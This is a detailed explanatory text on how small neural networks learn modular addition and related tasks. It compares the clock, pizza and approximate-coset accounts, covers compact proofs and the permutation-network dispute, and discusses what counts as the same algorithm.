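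Their explanation predicts that a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with full attention. They trained networks of width 1,024 at α = 1 and, after several tries, found one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Full attention therefore makes the clock possible but does not guarantee it. The standard student network has full attention and a width of only 128, so it should be on the clock side of the boundary if the boundary is similar for p = 113. The transition persisted when they added an "=" token, as in the student exercise, replaced ReLU with a smoother function, or gave the two inputs separate embeddings.

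Zhong and colleagues call the change between algorithms a sharp phase transition, like water freezing. They also describe it as continuous and suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. The line in their plots is weak evidence for sharpness because they drew it with logistic regression, which produces a dividing line even when the change is gradual. The preference for one algorithm or the other clearly changes with attention and width, but not every network fits neatly into one of the two groups.

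A network can also move from one pattern to the other as it trains. In a network with full attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like dependence on a − b early in training, which gradually faded.

### Networks without circles

The boundary applies only to networks whose embeddings form circles. To select these, Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of each network's embedding and calculated how much of each component a single wave could explain. The average of the four shares is the network's circularity, and they counted a network as circular if it reached 99.5 percent, which most networks did not.

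| Layers | Share of trained networks counted as circular |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The other networks also got every validation sum right. Some placed the numbers along a line, and others along three-dimensional curves that resemble Lissajous curves, which are traced by combining waves of different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues did not explain how these networks worked. Ziming Liu, one of the lead researchers, told Quanta Magazine (*How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, 2024) that about 40 percent of the algorithms they found were varieties of the clock or the pizza, and that the team had not been able to decipher the rest.

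The test probably rejects some networks that do use circles. When two circles are almost the same size, principal component analysis can fail to separate them and return directions that mix their frequencies. Such a network may miss the 99.5 percent threshold even though a Fourier transform of its embedding would show clean waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* similarly attributes the looping curves to plotting components that belong to different frequencies. The low percentages in the table therefore do not show that two thirds or more of the networks add by an unknown method.

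Many of Muşat's small networks found a non-circular solution, arranging their embeddings in a grid. On a perfect grid, each step in one direction adds a fixed number modulo p, and each step in the other direction adds a different fixed number. Adding the positions of a and b then gives a grid point for a + b, so the later layers only have to learn which regions of the grid correspond to which answer. These networks generalised less well than the circular ones. At the same weight decay, circular networks averaged 60 to 77 percent accuracy on unseen pairs, and non-circular ones averaged 35 to 52 percent. Between 0 and 18 of every 100 networks formed circles, depending on the weight decay.

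### What a student who knows only the clock would miss

Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks do not always rediscover a familiar algorithm, even on a task this simple. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights can make it learn a different procedure, or several imperfect copies of one procedure that run in parallel. They recommend mapping which algorithms appear under which conditions instead of explaining one network and assuming that the others match. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), however, argues that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm.

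A student who did the standard exercise on Model A could easily report that it uses the clock algorithm. The embedding and output weights would show the expected waves, and the clock formula would explain most of the variance in the logits.

Even an ablation could mislead the student. Keeping only the waves in a + b − c in a pizza network's logits replaces the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with its average, which turns the pizza formula into the clock formula. The nearly opposite pairs would then get the same scores as the others, and the loss would probably fall. In the standard exercise, a falling loss after this step counts as support for the clock, but here the network's logits would match the clock formula only because of the ablation.

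The size of the fit is more informative. A network that follows the pizza formula exactly, without active companion circles, can reach at most 81 percent on the clock formula, and Nanda and colleagues' main network reached 95 percent. Companion circles could raise that limit by cancelling much of the dependence on a − b, but they would have to appear in the embedding at twice the key frequencies. That network's embedding has only one substantial frequency besides the five key ones, so its logits are hard to explain as those of a pure pizza network.

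Students can check their own network by grouping the correct answer's logits by a − b before averaging or filtering. They can then keep one circle at a time and see which sums the network gets wrong. Errors concentrated at particular differences between the inputs are the clearest sign of the pizza algorithm, but they don't show up when the network uses all its circles at once.

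## Are the clock and the pizza really different algorithms?

The clock and the pizza differ as formulas because the clock multiplies waves to add two angles, while the pizza averages two points. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks differ in the same way. In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network follow one abstract method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In December 2025, an overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, reported that the first layers of clock and pizza networks have almost the same geometry and that the pure clock does not arise in ordinary training.

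### Adding with remainders

The Chinese remainder theorem applies when a modulus is the product of smaller numbers that share no factors. Each number below the modulus then has its own combination of remainders when divided by those smaller numbers. For a twelve-hour dial, the smaller numbers can be 3 and 4. Suppose we add 10 and 7. Divided by 3, both numbers leave 1, so their sum leaves 2. Divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the sum leaves 1. The hours that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the hours that leave 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 5 is in both lists, so it is the answer. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced lists a coset.

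The theorem cannot split a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. McCracken and colleagues started with composite moduli, where they expected networks to use exact cosets. With a modulus of 66, networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that matched no exact coset. Neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike, and the researchers therefore loosened the definition of a coset.

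### Approximate cosets and simple neurons

At p = 113, a wave of frequency 14 almost repeats every 8 numbers, so a neuron that uses it responds almost equally to 5, 13, 21 and 29. These numbers would belong to an exact coset if the modulus were 112, but with 113 they form an approximate coset, which is the set of numbers you can reach from a starting point by stepping forwards or backwards by a fixed amount that depends on the frequency. Each frequency roughly narrows the answer down to one such set, and the right answer is the number that all the sets share.

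McCracken and colleagues prove that if a first-layer neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* at the same frequency, it is active only on approximate cosets. They acknowledge that the proof is simple because their definition is so broad that every sinusoidal function satisfies it. The definition does not limit the number of steps, so an approximate coset can contain half of all the numbers. The theorem therefore adds little to the statement that each neuron uses one frequency. The case for their account depends on what trained neurons compute.

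McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its preactivation has the form

cos(wa + u) + cos(wb + v),

where u and v are fixed shifts. Its output weight for candidate c is then proportional to cos(wc + u + v). The preactivation contains no product of a wave in a with a wave in b. If attention had already carried out the clock's multiplication, such products would be present.

The simple formula closely fits the first MLP layer in transformers with constant or learned attention and in networks with no attention. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with their fitted formulas, accuracy stayed at 100 percent over a wide range of training settings. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons that contain products. The two findings are compatible because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs after ReLU, which itself creates products. In deeper transformers, products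 also appear in the preactivations from the second layer onwards.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that wide enough networks built from square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly, also add correctly. A square wave only sorts the numbers into two groups, so this result fits a description in terms of sets better than one in terms of rotations.

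### Why a few frequencies are enough

Each extra frequency eliminates a share of the wrong answers that the others leave close to the right one, so the number of frequencies needed to eliminate them all grows with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues prove a precise version for waves of equal height. If the number m of random frequencies satisfies

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/r) − 1),

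then with probability at least q, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than r × m. For p = 113, q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.6. A modulus ten times larger needs only about two more.

The number of frequencies in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve as McCracken and colleagues increased the modulus over several orders of magnitude. They point out that the exact theorem likewise splits a modulus into at most a logarithmic number of parts. This similarity is weak evidence for a special connection with the theorem, because any method that eliminates a fixed share of the candidates at each step needs a logarithmic number of steps.

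Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every frequency instead. Andrey Gromov constructed such a network from neurons that square their input. Depen Morwani and colleagues later proved that using every frequency gives the right answer the largest possible lead over the wrong ones. When McCracken and colleagues added a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, the number of frequencies dropped to a handful, but they do not know why.

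Using every frequency does not fully remove the pizza's weakness. He et al. analysed an idealised network that adds its inputs and squares the sum, with neurons spread evenly over all frequencies and shifts. The logit for candidate c is proportional to a score that starts at −1 and gains p/2 if c is the right answer, p/4 if c = 2a, and another p/4 if c = 2b (all modulo p). For 3 + 6 with p = 23, the right answer, 9, scores 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 12 each score 4.75, and all the others score −1. These false peaks come from the square of the pizza's factor cos(w(a − b)/2).

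### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the distinction on two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one labelled a pizza and the other a clock. In each network, they selected all the neurons with a given frequency, recorded their preactivations for every pair of inputs and calculated the principal components.

In both networks, the first two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. The pizza algorithm should produce a disc of midpoints, while the clock algorithm should produce a ring. A ring also has two components, so the evidence against the clock is that the disc is filled. In both networks, the neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

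The disc appears when each neuron shifts its two waves by the same amount. With u = v, the angle-sum identity gives

cos(wa + u) + cos(wb + u) = cos u × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin u × (sin wa + sin wb).

The preactivation of every neuron in the group is then a weighted sum of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. A table of these preactivations, with one row per pair of inputs and one column per neuron, has rank 2, meaning that weighted sums of two columns can reproduce all the others.

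If u and v vary independently, the neurons need four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The table then has rank 4, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the coordinates of the two circles flattens the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that have no attention and receive the two embeddings side by side. In those networks, four components each explained about a quarter of the variance.

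They prove that simple neurons whose two shifts follow the same distribution always produce either the rank-2 disc or the rank-4 torus, never the clock's ring. The theorem cannot show that the clock is impossible, because assuming simple neurons already excludes the products a clock needs. Their claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" therefore depends on measurements of trained networks.

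### Clock scores without a clock

Simple neurons can still produce logits that look like the clock's. The sum of the two waves in a preactivation equals

2 cos(w(a − b)/2 + (u − v)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + (u + v)/2).

As in the pizza algorithm, ReLU and the output weights turn the second factor into a wave in a + b − c. If the neurons' shifts are varied enough for the unwanted terms to cancel, each neuron contributes an amount proportional to

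|cos(w(a − b)/2 + (u − v)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

When u = v in every neuron, this is the pizza score. When the differences u − v are spread evenly around the circle, the first factor averages 2/π for every pair of inputs, so the result is a multiple of the clock score. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that wide networks add correctly in this case. The even spread also explains how the attention-free networks of Sager and colleagues, which receive their inputs side by side, could score like clocks on distance irrelevance.

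Many networks could lie between these extremes. If the shifts differ enough that the cosine of u − v averages about 0.5, the clock formula explains about 95 percent of the variance in these idealised logits. Nanda and colleagues measured the same percentage in the standard network, so that figure alone cannot show that attention multiplies the waves. Better evidence is that two of the network's attention heads form products.

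### Comparing hundreds of networks

Two published networks might be unusual, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four designs on addition modulo 59, with 703 networks of each. Two designs were the constant-attention and learned-attention transformers. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings, and the other placed them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. A neuron whose two shifts are equal is most active when a = b.

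Most of these pairs lay on or near the line a = b for both transformers, but they were spread widely for networks with side-by-side embeddings. The researchers compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. They also applied it to distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity, the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used to separate clocks from pizzas. The values can be compared within a column but not across columns.

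| Designs compared | Pairs with the strongest activation | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.20 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

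They also compared shapes by their Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained 100 networks of each design with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, both transformer designs and the networks with added embeddings mostly formed discs, while the networks with side-by-side embeddings formed a torus. In later layers, the shapes were discs or circles.

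The absence of circles in the first layer is evidence against a pure clock there. But Betti numbers are a coarse test because they do not show how a network produced a shape. The method also tends to miss small holes. Some logits appeared to form discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

### What still separates the two attention designs

The two transformers are similar but not identical, and every difference in the table is statistically significant. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the researchers trained the learned-attention networks with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay.

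The gradient symmetricity result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the two designs work the same way. By this measure, the transformer with learned attention is almost as far from the one with constant attention (0.78) as from networks that simply add the embeddings (0.97). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the 0.78 a very strong difference but conclude that the two transformers are very close under all metrics. They also infer from these distances that neither transformer performs vector addition, although their main argument is that the first layers of both form the disc produced by vector addition.

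They argue that the 2023 measures detect whether a neuron's two shifts are equal, rather than identify two separate algorithms. Networks with added embeddings scored near one extreme, and networks with side-by-side embeddings scored near the other. Learned-attention networks covered a wide range in between and overlapped with constant-attention networks, so neither measure could always tell the two types of transformer apart.

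Another difference is that the disc describes how the neurons respond to the 59 embeddings the network uses, while gradient symmetricity measures the effect of small changes to an embedding in any direction, including directions that move it off the learned circles. Two networks could therefore have identical preactivations for every question and still differ in gradient symmetricity.

Learned attention also affects the neurons directly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in these networks combine the simple formula with a wave in a + b, which the clock uses. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a wave. The neurons with this wave might help explain why, when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their clock network, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. A pure disc account does not predict that result.

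Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have therefore shown that the first layers of most learned-attention networks look much more like those of the pizza algorithm than Zhong and colleagues believed, but learned attention may still make a difference.

### How much detail counts as the same algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a road network in the same order but store their lists of places differently. A programmer would say that both programs use the same algorithm. The researchers relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description, which are the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the physical details of how it carries out the method. They think earlier researchers disagreed partly because they compared networks at different levels.

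This settles the question only if there is a principled way to choose the level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proves that if the level of description is left open, any two networks with the same outputs count as sharing an algorithm. Both fit the description "takes these inputs and gives these answers". By that standard, a clock and a memorised table of all 12,769 sums would be the same algorithm. Anyone who says two networks share an algorithm therefore has to specify which details matter.

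| Level of description | Are the clock and the pizza the same? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes, and a memorised table is the same too |
| Narrowing down the answer with several frequencies | Yes |
| The formula that combines the two inputs | No, one multiplies waves and the other averages points |
| The first layer of trained networks | Mostly, but some neurons in learned-attention networks contain products |

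Sun and Toneva also developed a test that scores how similar two networks are on a scale from 0 to 1. They make many variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task, then check how well a linear map can convert the internal values of one network into those of another, in both directions. They tried the test on transformers they had programmed to detect whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

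The disc and the torus would count as at least partly different under a test that requires a map in both directions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them as one class because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. No linear map can reverse this, because the map to the disc loses information. For example, the pairs (3, 6) and (6, 3) have the same midpoint but different positions on the torus.

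### Can a network have several correct explanations?

The dispute assumes that each network has one true algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possible explanation of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It contained 85 parts that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret what the neurons in each part represented. The researchers also put two different candidate algorithms through a strict test, altering internal values and comparing the effects with each algorithm's predictions, and both passed.

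When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. This number fell when they trained one network on several logic gates at once.

This result probably carries over only partly to modular addition. XOR has only four possible inputs, so its answers place few limits on an explanation, whereas an explanation of the standard addition network has to account for 113 logits on each of 12,769 inputs. Still, the result shows that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests.

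Researchers who study language models face a similar problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, an automatic search found different circuits when the input text changed, but those circuits did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested the circuits found by its own searches and found that they were not interchangeable. A difference in structure can therefore be real or a product of the search, so researchers have to test what each circuit does.

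Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that a network has no single correct breakdown into parts. They compare it to an organism, which biologists can study as cells, organs or a whole. They recommend judging a description by what it helps researchers predict and change. For modular addition, approximate cosets help predict how many frequencies a network will need, while the clock and pizza formulas help predict which sums it will get wrong when only one circle is left. Both descriptions can be useful, but choosing between them does not settle factual questions, such as whether a preactivation contains products.

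### What a teacher can say about the clock and the pizza

Papers from 2026 still use the older terms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* states that the standard network uses the clock algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a study of modular multiplication, presents the clock and the pizza as alternative algorithms but credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them.

A teacher can safely say that the standard network places numbers on a few circles and that its logits closely follow the clock formula. Saying that the network multiplies the waves in attention exactly as the clock requires is less safe, because ReLU neurons with unequal shifts can produce similar logits. The clock and the pizza are best taught as two idealised formulas that a real network may match to different degrees. It is too strong to tell students that learned attention always produces a clock, and the claim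 that it never does is best presented as a recent finding from networks with a modulus of 59.

Students can investigate this in the standard network (p = 113) by recording the preactivations of the 44 frequency-14 neurons for all 12,769 input pairs and calculating their principal components. Two components that form a filled disc would indicate a pizza, and two that form a ring would indicate a clock. Four components could mean either a torus or a disc mixed with a ring, so students would also need to check which waves the components contain. A torus has only waves in a or b alone, while a ring requires products of the two.

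## How complete is the explanation, and does it carry over to other operations?

Nanda and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2023 paper that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. This is fair for the embedding and output weights, because they found the waves by analysing those weights directly. But for the MLP layer in between, they ran the network on every pair of inputs and fitted sums of waves to the neurons' outputs. The fit shows that the outputs contain products such as cos wa cos wb, but doesn't explain how ReLU produces them or why the errors of hundreds of neurons cancel.

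Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, argue that the MLP therefore remained a black box. They say the same of the work by Zhong and colleagues, who confirmed by trying every input that the pizza's MLP doubles an angle. A complete list of a layer's inputs and outputs predicts its behavior perfectly without explaining how the layer works.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

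Yip and colleagues filled this gap for pizza networks. They trained 151 transformers with p = 59 and every attention fraction fixed at one half. In these networks, the midpoint of the two inputs lies in the direction m = w(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to turn this into a wave in w(a + b).

They found the answer in the shifts of the waves. A neuron's preactivation is proportional to cos(m + φ), and its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + ψ). In their main network, ψ is almost exactly twice φ, the relation that He and colleagues later derived from the training process. The shifts φ are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore resembles measuring the area under a curve with thin rectangles, which is called numerical integration. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is

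∫ ReLU(cos(m + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c), with φ running from −π to π.

To see why, write θ = m + φ and D = w(a + b − c). The ReLU factor is cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and zero elsewhere. The other factor becomes cos(2θ − D) = cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. Integrated over θ, the sine term cancels because it has opposite values at θ and −θ. That leaves cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ, which is ⅔. The angle doubling comes from the sum over neurons, not from any single neuron, because each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase.

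Even eight neurons give a reasonable approximation. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint's direction is 231.4 degrees. If the shifts are 45 degrees apart, four of the eight neurons are active. The table shows what these four add to the scores of the right answer, 2, and its neighbour, 3. It omits the midpoint's distance from the centre, which scales every score equally.

| Shift φ | ReLU output | Weight for c = 2 | Product | Weight for c = 3 | Product |
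|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.112 | −0.975 | −0.109 | −0.434 | −0.049 |
| 90° | 0.782 | 0.223 | 0.174 | 0.901 | 0.704 |
| 135° | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| 180° | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.139 | −0.901 | −0.562 |
| Sum | | | **0.895** | | **0.525** |

Each rectangle is 2π/8, or about 0.785, wide, so the areas are 0.70 and 0.41. The exact integrals are 0.67 and 0.42.

The trained network has roughly a hundred neurons per frequency. When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent of the integral's average size. They also proved a limit on the error without running the inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's error is at most twice the distance from the point where its neuron samples the curve, added up over the rectangle's width. Calculating this takes one pass over the neurons. For the absolute-value half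 of ReLU, which does the doubling, the proved limits are 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. A limit below 100 percent shows that the explanation captures something real, but these limits are more than ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say they do not know an efficient way to calculate how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

The explanation fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights shared the same main frequency. Of those 100, 78 closely followed the doubling rule at all their key frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spread shifts.

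Yip and colleagues' main network also confirms that a close fit to the clock formula is not evidence that attention multiplied anything. The pizza formula explained 86 percent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 98 percent, although its fixed attention cannot multiply waves. The reason is that ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute-value half alone gives logits that match the pizza formula at 99 percent. The linear half can only add a term for a to a term for b, but most neurons also contain a little of twice their main frequency, and at that frequency

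cos(wc − 2wa) + cos(wc − 2wb) = 2 cos w(a − b) × cos w(a + b − c).

With a negative weight, this has the same form as the score from Zhong and colleagues' companion circles, and it compensates for the same weak pairs. The integral does not show how the standard network works, since that network's attention can form products before the signal reaches the neurons.

### Grading an explanation by its proof

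Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of testing an explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn the explanation into a program that calculates this minimum from the network's weights. A record of the calculation is a proof, so a faster program gives a shorter, or more compact, proof.

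A program can compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. It can try every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time, or it can always return zero, which is a valid bound for any network but useless. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a high accuracy quickly. The program must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a vague or mistaken explanation lowers the bound.

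Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that have no MLP layers and output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The table shows three of the proofs, with results averaged over all the networks.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
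| No explanation; it tries all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses far more for a much smaller reduction in length. Gross and colleagues trace much of this loss to small, patternless errors in the network's matrices. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to assume the worst case, in which they add up. This may make the method hard to use on larger networks.

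An addition network has so few inputs that nobody needs a proof of its accuracy. Compact proofs are therefore useful here only for grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for good explanations in interpretability, notes that compact proofs assess accuracy and simplicity together. An ablation tests only whether an explanation matches the network, not whether it is simpler than the network.

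### Three explanations of the same permutation networks

Compact proofs were useful in a dispute about networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, and carrying out two in a row gives another permutation. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which still uses this task, describes it as filling in a 120-by-120 table. The network trains on 40 percent of the entries and has to predict the other 8,640. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters. The networks in the dispute have a separate embedding for each input, one layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

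Chughtai and colleagues extended the clock account to combining permutations in 2023. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse matrix of each candidate. The candidate's score is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries. For a rotation by an angle θ this sum is 2 cos θ, so the clock is a special case.

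They used the same kinds of evidence as the 2023 addition study. In their main network, the scores from two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits, and the same two accounted for almost all of the embeddings. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger representation's product matrices raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Replacing neurons' outputs with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 percent.

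Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks in the same way and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. For nearly every neuron, the input from each of the two permutations being multiplied took only a few distinct values, and permutations that shared a value formed a coset. One coset is the set of all 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

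One type of neuron helps to determine whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the permutation carried out first moves that object to place x, and the other permutation moves the object in place y to place 1. The combined permutation moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if x = y. The first permutation adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the preactivation, depending on x, and the other adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on y, so the two contributions cancel exactly when x = y. ReLU passes on a positive total, which rules out every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. A partner neuron with the signs reversed does the same for negative totals. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, the network can identify the whole permutation.

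Both accounts fit most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues. Stander and colleagues prove that counting the cosets a candidate shares with the true product gives scores that correlate with the matrix formula, so this correlation does not show which method the network uses. The ablations do not show this either, because removing information about the combined permutation ruins the answers however the network obtained it.

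Stander and colleagues therefore tested predictions specific to cosets. If a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from other totals, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because ReLU turns negative totals into zero. With this replacement, the average loss over 128 networks fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input's embedding reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent, as the coset account predicts. They wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network.

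Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold. The effects were in the same direction, so passing these tests was weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have counted strongly against it.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both earlier observations. Chughtai and colleagues' main representation uses four-by-four matrices. In four dimensions there are five evenly spaced vectors, like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions, and the matrices rearrange these vectors just as the permutations rearrange the five objects. Each neuron uses a pair of the vectors, b and b′. If ρ(x) is the matrix of permutation x, and v is a fixed vector shared by all the pairs, the score of candidate z for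 inputs x and y is

−(sum over all pairs of [b · ρ(z)b′] × ReLU[b · ρ(x)v − v · ρ(y)b′]).

The neuron's input is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. This sum is also the same for all permutations that send a given vector to the same place, which produces the cosets.

The formula works because changing x and y only changes which pair takes which place in the sum. At the right answer, the pairs that matter always consist of two different vectors. These point away from each other, so their product is negative, and the minus sign in front makes its contribution to the score positive. For a wrong candidate, some of the vectors line up, which lowers its score.

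To construct compact proofs for the two accounts, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows each account exactly, then calculated how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. An input counts as proved if the right answer's lead is larger than that difference. The coset account did not guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks. The new account guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

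The new account guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these lacked some of the pairs or did not share a single v, so the proofs had exposed real gaps in the explanation. All of the networks in this half still showed both of the patterns reported earlier. But a failed proof does not refute an account, because the result also depends on how researchers turn the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that their program for cosets may have been too pessimistic. The dispute therefore ended with strong evidence for one account in about half of the networks and no complete explanation of the rest.

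Both 2023 teams in the dispute described real patterns in the weights, but they wrongly assumed that these patterns determined the algorithm. Neither team had worked out how the neurons' outputs combine to give the answer. The same mistake could be made with modular addition, where cosets also appear in the approximate Chinese remainder account.

### Subtraction, multiplication and polynomials

*Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether other arithmetic operations produce similar waves. It uses one-layer transformers with p = 97, usually trained on 30 percent of the pairs.

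Subtraction should be almost the same task as addition, since it only changes a sign in the identities. In the subtraction networks, the embeddings used a few frequencies, as in addition, but the output weights contained much more of the cosine waves than of the sine waves. Furuta and colleagues also froze parts of trained networks and reused them for other tasks. An embedding from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa. The remaining layers of a subtraction network did not transfer to any of the tasks, including subtraction itself. However, when one network learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together, its logits showed the same pattern for addition and subtraction, so the tasks do not require the difference found between the separately trained networks.

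Multiplication looked quite unlike addition, with an embedding that contained all the frequencies in equal amounts, mostly as cosines. Furuta and colleagues say they could not write down an algorithm for it because there is no trigonometric identity for the cosine of a product. But the numbers may have been in the wrong order for the Fourier transform. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which leaves 5. If the numbers are placed around a circle in order of their exponents, the Fourier transform taken in that order shows one frequency, but taken in the ordinary order it shows all of them equally. This matches what Furuta and colleagues saw, so the dense spectrum is not evidence that multiplication networks lack a simple wave algorithm.

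Results for polynomials were mixed:

| Operation modulo 97 | Did the network generalise? | Fourier pattern |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Yes | Embedding like multiplication, output weights like addition |
| ab + a + b | Yes | Similar to multiplication |
| (a + b)², (a + b)³ | Yes | A few frequencies in the embedding |
| a² + ab + b² | No | No clear pattern |

The second row makes sense because ab + a + b = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. Furuta and colleagues conclude that networks learn a polynomial more easily if it can be factored, by which they mean rewritten in terms of a + b or a − b. In the ordinary sense, a² + ab + b² can be factored too, since modulo 97 it equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b). The network may have failed because these factors are harder to discover.

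The network in the last row never learned its task, so the missing pattern there is little evidence of how networks compute such polynomials. A more serious limitation is that Furuta and colleagues only partly explain the networks that succeeded. They assumed that waves and trigonometric identities could solve all of these tasks, and they acknowledge that they derived exact algorithms in only a few cases. For most operations, they describe which waves a network contains without explaining how it uses them.

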